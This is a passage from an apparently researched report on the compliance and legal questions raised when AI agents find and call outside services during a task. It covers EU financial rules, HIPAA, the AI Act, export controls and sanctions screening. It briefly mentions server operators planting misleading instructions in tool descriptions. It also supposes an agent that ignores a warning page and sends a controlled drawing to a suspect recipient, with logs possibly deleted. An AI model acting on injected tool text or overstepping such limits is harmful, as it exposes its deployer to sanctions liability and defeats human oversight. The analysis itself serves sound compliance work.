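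The bank then enters the contract in a register of information, which it must keep current and make available to its supervisor. The register identifies suppliers by an official company code as well as by name. In 2024 the European supervisory authorities held a trial run with about 1,000 financial firms, and only 6.5% of the registers they analysed passed every data check. Those firms had chosen their suppliers deliberately and had the contracts on file, so a register that an agent filled with servers' self-reported names would be much worse.

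Luke Scanlon of the law firm Pinsent Masons says in *Agentic AI changes supplier due diligence for financial services firms, say experts* that when important software is investigated, the supplier often completes detailed questionnaires, proves that it holds security certificates and explains the weak points in its own supply chain. His colleague Yvonne Dunn says banks should now also ask whether a supplier uses agents for work that people used to do. If no person approves an agent's steps, she expects the bank to require automatic stops that disable the agent when it attempts something outside strict limits.

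DORA sets no minimum time for any of this. The figures for private firms come largely from companies that sell onboarding software, and they don't all measure the same period. The figure for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is firmer. In 2025 the agency that runs it reported cutting the wait for an authorisation from more than a year to about five weeks, not counting the months a supplier may spend preparing. Five weeks is roughly 600,000 times as long as the five seconds Jones's Paris system takes to call four services. Faster questionnaires and audits couldn't plausibly close that gap, so an agent can use a new supplier during a task only if the rules don't require the full process for that supplier.

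### Does one call make a supplier?

DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems to one or more users "on an ongoing basis". Suppose a bank's agent asks an unfamiliar data company for one exchange rate and never uses the company again. On the natural reading, the company has not served the bank on an ongoing basis, so the assessment, the mandatory terms and the register entry do not apply. A supervisor could reply that the phrase describes the service, which the company runs all year, rather than the bank's use of it. DORA's preamble supports a broad reading of the definition. The bank's reading fits the grammar better, because "on an ongoing basis" modifies providing a service *to users*, but the question is unsettled.

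Even if the bank is right, the exemption would not last long. An agent that finds the service useful will call it again, and nobody can tell at the first call whether there will be a second. An account or a paid access key also suggests a continuing relationship.

A bank might have its agent verify 300 customer addresses a month, each with a different service. No supplier would then serve the bank on an ongoing basis, although the bank would always depend on address checks. A supervisor would be unlikely to accept that the bank had avoided the rules by dividing the work among many suppliers, and would probably ask about the function being performed, which is where DORA's own assessment begins. The bank's general duties under DORA to manage technology risk and protect data in transit would apply in any case.

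American banking supervisors took a different approach in June 2023, when the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third-party relationships. The guidance describes a life cycle much like DORA's, with planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination, and the agencies expect a bank to keep an inventory of its relationships. But it defines a relationship as any "business arrangement" between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise", and the agencies add that one can exist without a contract or payment. The arrangement does not have to be ongoing, so one call to a free service probably counts, unless a bank can argue that reading a public web page is not an arrangement.

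Counting as a relationship creates less work for a bank under this guidance than under DORA, because the agencies expect oversight in proportion to risk. They also accept that a bank sometimes cannot get all the information it wants about a supplier. The bank should then record the gap, consider the risk it creates and look at alternatives. A bank could plausibly handle the exchange-rate call by allowing its agents in advance to query public data sources, provided they send nothing about customers. It would then be approving a kind of call rather than a company. Scanlon makes a similar allowance for the tools a supplier itself uses, which may need minimal due diligence if their use is only incidental.

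The 2023 guidance does not have the force of law, but the agencies' separate information security standards are binding. They require a bank to exercise due diligence in choosing any service provider that gets access to customer information, such as a loan file, and to have a contract that requires the provider to protect that information. These requirements apply whatever the size or length of the job. An American bank's agent therefore has some freedom to consult unvetted suppliers, but not when the request contains customer data.

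### Health data needs a contract first

US health privacy law has stricter rules about contracts but requires much less investigation. The rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to hospitals, clinics, health insurers and some others. An outside company that handles identifiable health information on a clinic's behalf is a "business associate". The clinic may disclose the information only after the company has given satisfactory assurances, in a written contract, that it will protect the information. The contract must limit how the company uses the data, require it to report breaches, and require it to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, where feasible.

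Even a single job can require a business associate contract if the supplier handles patient records. Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina gave the X-ray films of about 17,300 patients to a company that had offered to convert them to digital images in exchange for the silver in the films. The clinic had not signed such a contract, and in 2016 it agreed to pay $750,000 to settle the case with the federal health department. An agent that sends a patient's notes to a transcription service it has just found would also be sharing records without a contract, though far fewer of them.

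But HIPAA does not require the clinic to audit the company or supervise its work. An electronic contract is valid if it meets the ordinary requirements of contract law, and some large cloud companies already let customers accept a standard business associate contract online. If a transcription service published such a contract and the clinic had authorised its agent to accept it, the two could meet the contract requirement in seconds. The clinic would know very little about the company, but it would have a promise it could enforce, and the company would be directly liable to the regulator for many breaches.

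Two kinds of call need no such contract. A clinic may send a patient's record to another doctor for treatment, so an agent that finds a cardiologist with a free appointment can pass on the referral. The rule also does not cover information that the clinic has properly stripped of identifiers.

### Suppliers of suppliers

Onward calls by a supplier's agent are awkward for most of these rules, though not for the same reason.

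Under DORA, a contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a service that supports a critical or important function. A 2025 Commission regulation also requires the supplier to announce material changes to its subcontracting early enough for the bank to assess them and object. A supplier gives no such notice when its agent finds a translation service during a task. The requirements are lighter for less important functions, and the register needs to show only subcontractors that effectively underpin a critical or important service.

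Under HIPAA, the transcription company must sign a contract with any subcontractor that receives the patient's notes, and that subcontractor must do the same with the next. The clinic need not know who the subcontractors are. By contrast, the European data protection authorities think a controller should have the name of every sub-processor readily available.

The US banking guidance suits agents best here because it covers how a supplier selects and oversees its subcontractors, as well as how much it relies on them. A bank can examine how a supplier chooses subcontractors before anyone knows which companies it will choose. For instance, the bank could ask what the supplier's agent checks before calling another company's service, and which data the agent may never pass on.

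### The AI Act adds duties for the maker of the agent

All these rules bind the organisation that buys a service. The EU's AI Act instead places most of its duties on the provider of an AI system, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the Paris case, the provider is the software vendor, unless the employer built the system itself. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

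The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission takes the view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions cover them, but calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary". Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU legislators postponed the dates in 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

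Article 25(4) is the provision closest to supplier approval. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in it must specify, by written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, reads the duty as covering every such supplier except those that offer their inputs under a free and open-source licence. On that reading, the Paris vendor would need an agreement with each of the four services its agent calls. The amended text has no exemption for small jobs or single calls.

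The open-source exception is of limited help. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, developers who release free tools to the public should not have to take on these duties towards whoever uses them. Many MCP servers are open-source programs, and a vendor that downloads one needs no agreement with the author. But a downloaded program often involves no outside party. If a company runs the same program as a paid online service, the licence covers the code, and the company's terms of service govern access to its computers. The company could argue that it offers a "service" under an open licence, since the exception uses that word. But it is hard to see why the exception should protect it when the provider's questions concern how the company handles data, not how the code works.

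The 2026 amendments changed this paragraph but kept the requirement for a written agreement. The paragraph also lets the Commission's AI Office publish voluntary model terms, free of charge and "in an easily usable electronic format". If those terms are good, a tool operator might sign them in advance and publish its acceptance for any provider to take up. That would remove the need to negotiate, but only for operators that know about the Act and want this business.

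### Watching what the agent deals with

Article 72 is easier to reconcile with run-time discovery because it concerns what has already happened. The provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs over its lifetime. Where relevant, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires this to include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The provider can start that analysis from the logs, so it does not have to know the other system's name beforehand.

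Jones doubts that the duty covers ordinary tools, since a salary calculator or a company register is not an AI system. However, the European Commission's *Recital 155*, in the preamble, extends the analysis to interaction with "other devices and software". A recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks, but it guides interpretation, and this one makes it better to read the duty as covering ordinary tools.

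Access is a more serious obstacle than scope. A provider can record what its agent sent and received, but it can't see inside a service that another company runs. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic*, published by Stanford Law School, lists this loss of visibility over chains of action among the main risks of calling tools at run time. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example of how much can go wrong unseen. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and the first gives each patient a risk score that others rely on. Its vendor releases a routine update that improves the score for elderly patients. A later system, which watches for patients getting worse after surgery, has alarm thresholds based on the old scores, so its performance may decline even though nobody has changed it.

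The hospital at least knows its four vendors, but an agent that used a different scoring service each week would give the provider no stable combination to study. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. It could use them to specify what a log of outside tools should contain.

### Is a new tool a new system?

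A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out this conformity assessment itself. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under *Recital 128*, the modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

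Jones argues that this cannot work for agents, because nobody can foresee tools that did not exist at the time of the assessment. Donnelly, whose company sells AI governance software, argues that if every call to a new service is a substantial modification, the provider must reassess the system constantly, which he calls absurd. But if no call is, a system's risks can change greatly without anyone reassessing it. He still thinks the Act can handle much of the problem through standards, guidance and other secondary measures.

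*AI Agents Under EU Law*, by Luca Nannini and co-authors, takes a middle position. It says that an agent selecting tools from a documented catalogue is not undergoing a substantial modification, provided that the provider foresaw, tested and risk-assessed that behaviour. It treats an agent that develops new patterns of tool use, or combines tools to go beyond its documented uses, as the hardest case, but does not conclude that this is a substantial modification. The law firm Bristows makes the same distinction in its *Spotlight on agentic AI*, saying that foreseen choices are "unlikely" to count as substantial modifications.

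Jones's argument needs two premises. The first, that calling a new tool changes the system at all, has some support. Schnurr lists adding external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risk profile and so affect compliance. But he is describing a system that somebody has altered, whereas the vendor may have sold the Paris agent with the ability to find tools. If so, calling a new tool may not make the agent a different product, just as visiting a new site does not make a web browser a different product.

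The other premise is that the provider must foresee each tool, but Article 3(23) requires the provider to have foreseen the change. A vendor can foresee that its agent will meet unfamiliar psychometric services without being able to name one. Jones could find better support in the European Commission's *Article 43*. Under that text, changes to a system that continues to learn fall outside the definition if the provider "pre-determined" and documented them. "Pre-determined" is more exacting than "foreseen", and it would be very difficult to pre-determine the effect of a tool that does not exist. But the passage concerns systems that keep learning after sale, and an agent can pick a new tool without learning in that sense.

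Schnurr observes that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they draw the initial assessment. A broad description, such as one that lets the agent use any suitable service, makes later changes less likely to count as modifications. But it also makes the first assessment much harder to pass, because the vendor must show that the system is accurate, robust and secure across everything it describes. No vendor can test an agent against every psychometric service that might one day exist. Jones's practical objection therefore still holds, but it applies to the original assessment, not to the definition of a modification.

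That also resolves much of Donnelly's dilemma. Under the definition, an unforeseen call matters only if it affects compliance or purpose, so there is no need to choose between all new calls and none. A second salary calculator that returns the same kind of figure probably affects neither, but a service that scores applicants' facial expressions probably affects compliance and might be unlawful for other reasons.

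The text supports Nannini and colleagues when the catalogue is fixed. It supports them less when the catalogue grows, because the provider cannot have tested a server that joined yesterday. Their position also depends on telling a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They propose that providers keep dated snapshots of an agent's tool catalogue, memory and rules, and monitor its behaviour against the original assessment. Without such records, they argue, the provider cannot measure whether a substantial modification has occurred, and a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot lawfully go on the EU market. They wrote in April 2026, before the Digital Omnibus took effect. For recruitment agents, their conclusion now applies from December 2027.

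Donnelly's argument depends on secondary measures being able to fill the gaps, and they may be able to do so for substantial modification. *Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on that concept and on Article 25, and these were in preparation in June 2026. Schnurr points to a possible model in draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, under which a software update appears to be a substantial modification if it creates new ways to attack the product. By that test, connecting to an unknown server would often appear to be one too, because the server's operator can write misleading instructions into the tool descriptions.

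Donnelly's evidence that the machinery already works is weaker. He cites the Digital Omnibus, but that is an amending law, not a secondary measure, and he acknowledges that the proposal did not specifically address agents. He also concedes that Article 25(4) assumes relationships that exist before the task, and that new legislation will be necessary to bring in tool operators who may not know that an agent is using them. He and Jones therefore largely agree about the supplier nobody has vetted. They disagree about how much of the Act fails along with Article 25(4), and Donnelly's argument is stronger on this point because the monitoring duty and the definition of a modification can both accommodate some discovery at run time.

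Read this way, the Act treats the five degrees of discovery roughly as follows.

| What the agent finds | Could the first assessment cover it? | Is there a written agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool on an approved server | Yes, if the provider planned for tools of that kind | Yes, though it may need updating |
| A new server from an approved catalogue | Perhaps, if the provider assessed the catalogue's rules of entry | Only if the operator signed on joining |
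| A server from an open registry | Only by testing how the agent chooses and what it may send | No |
| An ordinary website or API | Only by testing how the agent chooses and what it may send | No, and the operator may not know that an agent is calling |
| An onward call by a counterparty's agent | Only through limits on the first counterparty | At most with the first counterparty |

A deployer can become the provider by accident. Suppose the Paris vendor assessed its system with a fixed set of tools, and the employer then connects the system to an open registry so that it can find more. If that change is a substantial modification, Article 25(1) makes the employer the provider, and the employer must then carry out a new assessment and make the written agreements.

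The same article also makes a company the provider if the company changes an ordinary system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. But a general office assistant might find a psychometric service by itself and start scoring applicants because somebody in the personnel department asked for "the best three". Schnurr considers the article poorly suited to a system whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because no operator has deliberately put it to that use.

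## Do export controls and sanctions permit dealing with a party just found?

Export controls and sanctions mostly let a company deal with anyone, including a party just found, unless a rule forbids the party, the place, the item or the use. The GDPR and the banking rules, by contrast, require a contract with many suppliers. An agent can send an ordinary file to a service it has just found without breaking export controls or sanctions, but the company has to be sure that no prohibition applies. A program can instantly check a name against a list of forbidden parties, but it will have much more trouble finding out who owns a company or what that company will do with a drawing.

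### Permission unless a rule forbids it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and most other commercial goods, software and technology. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a company needs a licence only where the regulations expressly require one. Whether they do depends on five facts: the item's classification, its destination, its end user, its end use, and any other conduct, such as financing, that supports a weapons project.

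Some of the prohibitions depend on both the item and the country, so a company may send a certain machine design to Britain without a licence but need one to send it to Vietnam. Others concern embargoed countries, weapons programmes or named parties. The best-known list of names is the Entity List, which covers organisations that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Whenever a listed organisation is a party to the transaction, even as an intermediary, BIS requires a licence to the extent that the organisation's entry specifies. The list restricts what a company may send, so an agent can still request a price through a listed company's website, as long as it sends nothing that the EAR cover.

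Economic sanctions go further, barring Americans from almost all dealings with the "blocked" persons listed by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Americans may not pay a blocked company or accept its services, so even a free tool call to its server can break the law. US law exempts information that already exists, such as a published article, but a result that a server computes on request probably falls outside the exemption.

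If a program misreads a name while checking a list of forbidden parties, it lets a bad supplier through and nobody notices, whereas the same mistake with a list of permitted parties turns away a good supplier and somebody complains. A list of forbidden parties also cannot include a company that its owners registered last week under a new name. However, it requires no earlier contact with the counterparty, so an agent can use any of the thousands of services that nobody has examined.

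For the most sensitive items, export law does require the counterparty to be approved in advance. A licence names the parties who may receive an item, and BIS approves particular foreign companies under its "validated end-user" programme to receive certain items without a licence for each shipment.

### When a tool call is an export

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include any transmission of an item out of the United States. If an agent puts a technical drawing in the arguments of a tool call to a server in Singapore, the company has exported the drawing to Singapore, whichever countries the data pass through on the way.

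Most tool calls contain nothing of this kind. The regulations cover "technology", which roughly means information necessary to develop, make, use or repair an item. They do not cover published information, the results of fundamental research or the contents of published patents.

A call can be an export even if the data never leave the country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign person can be a company that is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there, so a call to a server in Virginia can still be an export. The regulations define a release as an inspection that reveals the technology to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange with one. A company could argue that a drawing has not been released if only software processes it, but the definition of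 a deemed export also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, so a careful company would not rely on that argument.

Having an agent send a link and a password instead of the file, as A2A's message format allows, makes little difference to whether a company needs authorisation. A company that hands over "access information", such as a password or decryption key, needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself if it knows that an unauthorised release will result.

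The regulations do exclude some encrypted data. BIS (2016) updated the controls on technology that companies send or store electronically, including through cloud computing. Under the present text, sending or storing technology is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption, so that it stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
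- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

This helps a company that keeps encrypted backups with a foreign cloud provider, because the provider cannot read them. But a simulation service has to read the drawing to do its work. Decrypting it counts as a release, so the company needs whatever authorisation an export would have needed. The parallel rule for military technical data is more explicit. It requires the intended recipient to be the sender, an American in the United States, or somebody authorised to receive the data, according to FindLaw's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. Encryption by itself therefore doesn't make it lawful to send a drawing to an unknown recipient who will decrypt it.

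### What the company is supposed to know

Several prohibitions apply only if the exporter acts knowingly. The fifth, for example, forbids knowingly sending an item without a licence to a prohibited end user or for a prohibited end use. BIS defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. The authorities can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. A commentary on NYU's compliance blog calls this standard an equal alternative to actual knowledge and expects regulators to use it.

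BIS's "know your customer" guidance on meeting this standard is surprisingly favourable to quick dealings. Unless there are "red flags", a company has no general duty to verify what a customer says about itself, and may rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in its own export documents. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an employer has to judge whether a processor's guarantees are sufficient.

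If there is a red flag, the company must investigate. If it cannot resolve the concern, it should drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS. Examples of red flags include a customer with little or no business background, a customer reluctant to discuss the end use, and an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. Most of the examples are written for an exporter that is selling something. A simulation service receives the drawing as a supplier, so it places no order that could look out of place and never offers to pay cash for an expensive machine. But many services in an open registry would raise the red flag for little or no business background.

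The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. BIS can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's own, but the guidance does not address what software has read. Suppose an agent opens a page stating that a service works for a Chinese military laboratory, ignores it, and sends the service the drawing anyway. The company would find it hard to argue that it did not know, since the page is in its logs. Its case would be even weaker if it had configured the agent to skip such pages or delete the logs, because BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor.

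BIS sends some warnings about parties or transactions by letter to individual firms and never puts them on a public list. *Avoid Export Diversion to Russia with Enhanced Screening* describes one type, the "Project Guardian" request, in which BIS asks a company to watch for a particular party or item and to refuse or suspend matching orders. Such a letter will not stop an agent from dealing with the named party unless somebody adds the name to the software that screens the agent's calls.

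BIS has already accepted automated checks on recipients that nobody approved by name. For certain encryption software that foreigners can download, the EAR let an access control system check each requesting computer's address for signs of a foreign government. The system must also notify the requester of the export rules and obtain an acknowledgement, which can be electronic. No person has to review each download. The rule covers one kind of product and the check is crude, but BIS could write a similar rule for low-risk tool calls.

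### Owners who appear on no list

US sanctions extend to companies that OFAC has never named. OFAC's 50 percent rule, as summarised in JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, directly or indirectly, individually or together. If one blocked person owns 30% of a simulation service and another owns 25%, the service is blocked. It is also blocked if a blocked person owns half of a holding company that owns half of the service, even though that person's economic share is only a quarter. In either case, searching OFAC's list for the service's name would find nothing.

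OFAC may impose a civil penalty on anyone who deals with a blocked party, even if they did not know, and had no reason to know, that the party was blocked. In 2025 the maximum penalty per violation was the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. In practice OFAC reduces penalties for companies that had a sound compliance programme, so a screening check lowers the likely penalty but does not remove the liability.

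Discovering the problem afterwards creates further duties. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that if a customer tells a bank to wire money to a blocked person, the bank should freeze the funds and report them within 10 business days. An agent with a payment account could trigger that deadline without anyone at the company noticing.

BIS tried to bring its own lists into line with the 50 percent rule in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to unlisted companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule also added a red flag that reversed the usual presumption, so that an exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not determine the owner's share would need a licence unless an exception applied. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, after an agreement between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension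 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. On the day BIS published the extension, China also extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

In December 2026, therefore, a half-owned subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is not automatically subject to the list, but a half-owned subsidiary of a blocked person is blocked. A deployer that builds its checks around the current Entity List rule may have to rebuild them in January.

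Ownership is becoming more important in chip controls too. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The rule concerns advanced chips and large amounts of computing power, so it would not affect most tool calls.

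A forbidden party can also hide behind intermediaries that it does not own. MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports that, according to the US Treasury, the Russian financial company A7 uses hundreds of "sub-agents" (ordinary payment firms, not AI agents) so that no sanctioned customer appears in the payment chain. PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) describes Treasury guidance under which the risk may come from a bank that the payer never chose. An agent that screens only the seller's name and then pays through whatever route the seller offers has not checked the banks and intermediaries on that route.

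### A drawing for a pump

Suppose an engineering firm in Ohio has designed a pump for corrosive chemicals. The firm's AI agent needs to simulate the flow through the pump, has no suitable tool, and finds a simulation service in Singapore. The service requires the full drawing, with materials and tolerances.

The agent first needs the drawing's classification. Some pumps of this kind are on the US control list because they could be used in a chemical weapons plant, and the list also covers the technology for making them. An engineer and an export specialist normally decide the classification when the firm creates the design. If they record it in the file, a program can read it instantly. But the agent might convert the drawing into a three-dimensional mesh or summarise the tolerances in a table, and these new files may contain the controlled information without the classification.

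Next, a program can check the destination almost instantly against a chart in the regulations that shows which kinds of control apply to which countries. For chemical equipment of this type, the firm needs no licence to export to members of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. Singapore is not a member, so this drawing needs a licence. If the agent enters the wrong country, the result may be wrong.

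To help exporters check parties, the US government publishes a Consolidated Screening List, which combines the main lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. A free programming interface accepts a name or address and can return approximate matches with a score. Addresses matter because BIS lists some that present a high risk of diversion without naming any company there, and the licence requirement then covers every company that uses the address. *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* reports that BIS encourages exporters to screen customers against the combined list and to research new or unfamiliar ones thoroughly. The interface can screen a customer in about a second, but the agent must send it the operator's legal name, which MCP messages don't reliably supply.

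The screening list omits some companies that blocked persons own. To check who owns a company, a program can query a commercial ownership database or buy an extract from Singapore's company register, which names shareholders. If the only shareholder is a company in a country that keeps ownership secret, the program can't trace ownership any further, and a person has to decide whether to ask for more documents or look for another service.

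To check the end use, the agent can ask the service what it will do with the drawing and keep the reply. The firm may rely on that answer if there are no red flags. A language model could also check the answer against the service's website for contradictions. But someone has to be responsible for deciding that a suspicious fact has an innocent explanation, and under the guidance, senior officials should evaluate such information.

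The only remaining option is to apply for a licence. BIS estimates that its application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. The government's review takes far longer, and an executive order gives officials up to 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the President. The licence covers only the parties and transaction in the application, so a licence for one Singaporean simulation service does not cover its competitor.

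| Check | What a program can do in seconds | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Read a label on the file | Classify a new design, or a file that the agent has derived from one |
| Destination | Look up the country on the chart | Resolve doubt about where the recipient really is |
| Party | Search the Consolidated Screening List by name and address | Decide whether a near match is the same company |
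| Ownership | Query a register or a commercial database | Follow a chain that the records do not complete |
| End use | Request a statement and look for contradictions | Resolve a red flag |
| Licence | Find an existing licence and compare its terms | Apply for a new one and wait for the government |

The Ohio agent must stop at the second check unless the firm already holds a licence for this service. If the service were British, the agent could send the drawing without a licence, provided the remaining checks raised no problem. It could send a drawing of an ordinary shelf bracket to nearly any country that is not under embargo, again after checking the party and the use. Checking the classification and destination first saves time, because they settle many cases before anyone has to investigate the company.

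The firm could also avoid the export by downloading the simulation program and running it in Ohio, or by sending the drawing to an American company in the United States, which the regulations do not treat as an export. If the American company's own agent then sent the drawing on to Singapore, that company would be the exporter, but the Ohio firm could share the liability if it knew this would happen.

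### How often does name screening fail?

Name screening can flag an innocent company whose name resembles a listed one, or miss a listed company whose name is written differently. Looser matching reduces misses but increases false alarms.

False alarms far outnumber correct ones because listed companies are rare. Suppose an agent screens 10,000 operators, two of which are on a list, with a tool that catches 95% of listed names and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The tool will produce about 100 false alarms and two correct ones, so roughly 98% of the alerts are false. These figures are invented, but banks and software vendors commonly report that more than nine in ten of their alerts are false.

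Language models seem to screen names much better than older software. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), Allen and Hatfield of the US Federal Reserve Board compared four families of models with common "fuzzy matching" methods, which score how similar two strings of letters are. On average, the models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and raised the detection rate by 11%. In the example above, a 92% reduction would leave about eight false alarms for a person to examine. However, the models were more than 10,000 times slower. This is a serious obstacle for a bank that screens a huge stream of payments, but much less of one for an agent about to make a single call. Allen and Hatfield propose using fuzzy matching for the easy cases and a language model for the uncertain ones.

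Small differences in how a party is recorded can cause screening to miss it. In 2019 Apple agreed to pay $466,912 after its App Store continued to deal with a Slovenian software company that OFAC had blocked. Apple's screening tool had failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's system, with "SIS d.o.o.", the name on OFAC's list. Apple had also failed to screen the company's owner, whom its records listed as an account administrator rather than a developer.

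Microsoft's case, which it settled with OFAC and BIS in 2023 for about $3.3 million, is closer to the problem of onward calls. Microsoft sold software through resellers and often lacked complete information about the final customer. Its screening also missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, and unlisted companies that were blocked because of their listed owners. Better matching might have caught the names in foreign scripts, but Microsoft could not have screened customers whose names it never received.

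Allen and Hatfield's test has a similar limit, because it measured how well software compares names and addresses that it already has. The operator of an MCP server can choose a name that resembles nothing on any list. For possible matches, OFAC has long compared the whole entry, including the type of party, the address and other details, instead of relying on the name. Mr. Sanctions' *September 9, 2026* (2026) records that OFAC revised several answers on this subject in September 2026. A reviewer would have little to compare if an agent card contained only a name and a web address.

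### Bulk data about Americans

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, which took effect in April 2025, applies similar methods to personal data. It restricts access by six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and by "covered persons" connected with them. A foreign company is a covered person if its main place of business is in one of these countries, or if such a country or other covered persons own half or more of it. The department can also designate people and companies by name, but most covered persons are not on any list, so checking names will not identify them.

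The rule applies when dealings with the same party over twelve months involve health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, or biometric identifiers for more than 1,000. An agent that sends a service the records of 1,000 new patients each month would pass the health threshold in the eleventh month, although no single call looked unusual. The rule still applies if names are removed or the data is encrypted, so it is stricter on this point than the EAR.

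Above the threshold, the rules depend on the kind of deal. A vendor agreement, in which a covered person provides a service in return for payment or something else of value, is lawful only if the American company meets federal security requirements. These include controls that keep the covered person from seeing the sensitive data in usable form. The company must also run a compliance programme with procedures for verifying its vendors' identities. Nobody has carried out those procedures for a vendor that an agent found a few seconds ago.

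Selling the data or licensing access to them is data brokerage, which the rule generally forbids with covered persons. An American seller dealing with any other foreign company must obtain a contract that bars the buyer from reselling the data to a country of concern or a covered person, and must report known or suspected breaches of that contract. The rule requires a contract even with permitted buyers because the government cannot otherwise control where the data go next.

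These prohibitions apply only to a company that knew, or reasonably should have known, what it was doing, so the rule is more lenient in this respect than OFAC's sanctions. A company that lets an agent send large files of health records to strangers would still struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

### Europe and China

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, works much like the EAR. Sending listed technology electronically to someone outside the EU is an export and needs an authorisation. An individual authorisation covers one exporter and one end user or consignee. However, a general authorisation lets exporters that meet its conditions send most listed items to trusted countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Switzerland. Like an adequacy decision under the GDPR, it depends mainly on the destination. An agent in Paris could therefore use this authorisation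 to send many controlled drawings to a newly found British service, but not to one in Singapore.

Items not on the EU list can also need an authorisation, for instance if they may contribute to chemical weapons or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify its national authority and wait for a decision. Unlike the American rules, the EU regulation does not expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted data. EU sanctions are more lenient than OFAC's, since they generally protect people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking them.

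In October 2026, China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the final version keeps that exclusion, a foreign agent could find and call a Chinese AI service without causing an export of the model. The exclusion would not obviously help a Chinese company whose own agent uploads restricted technology to a foreign service, because the technology itself would leave China.

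### Enforcement so far

No American or European authority appears to have published an enforcement case or specific guidance about an AI agent that chose a forbidden counterparty. The absence of cases is only weak evidence that agents are complying. Microsoft's violations ran from 2012 to 2019 and it did not settle until 2023, so penalties for what agents did in 2026 might not appear until the 2030s. Official guidance may not arrive soon either. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

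OFAC held Apple responsible for a mistake that its tool made automatically. An authority would probably treat an agent's error the same way and hold the deployer responsible, even though no employee made the choice. A court would find it harder to decide whether facts that only the agent had read count as the company's knowledge. If they do, an honest mistake could become a knowing violation, which carries criminal penalties under export law.

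## Can an agent judge for itself whether a new service is safe?

Approval in advance would matter less if agents could tell safe services from harmful ones on finding them. Some of the best models of 2026 resist nearly all the known attacks that researchers have tried on them, but many models in ordinary use do not. Most of what an agent can read about a new service comes from the seller. Even an agent that is rarely wrong will eventually accept a harmful service if it chooses often enough.

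### The description is an advertisement

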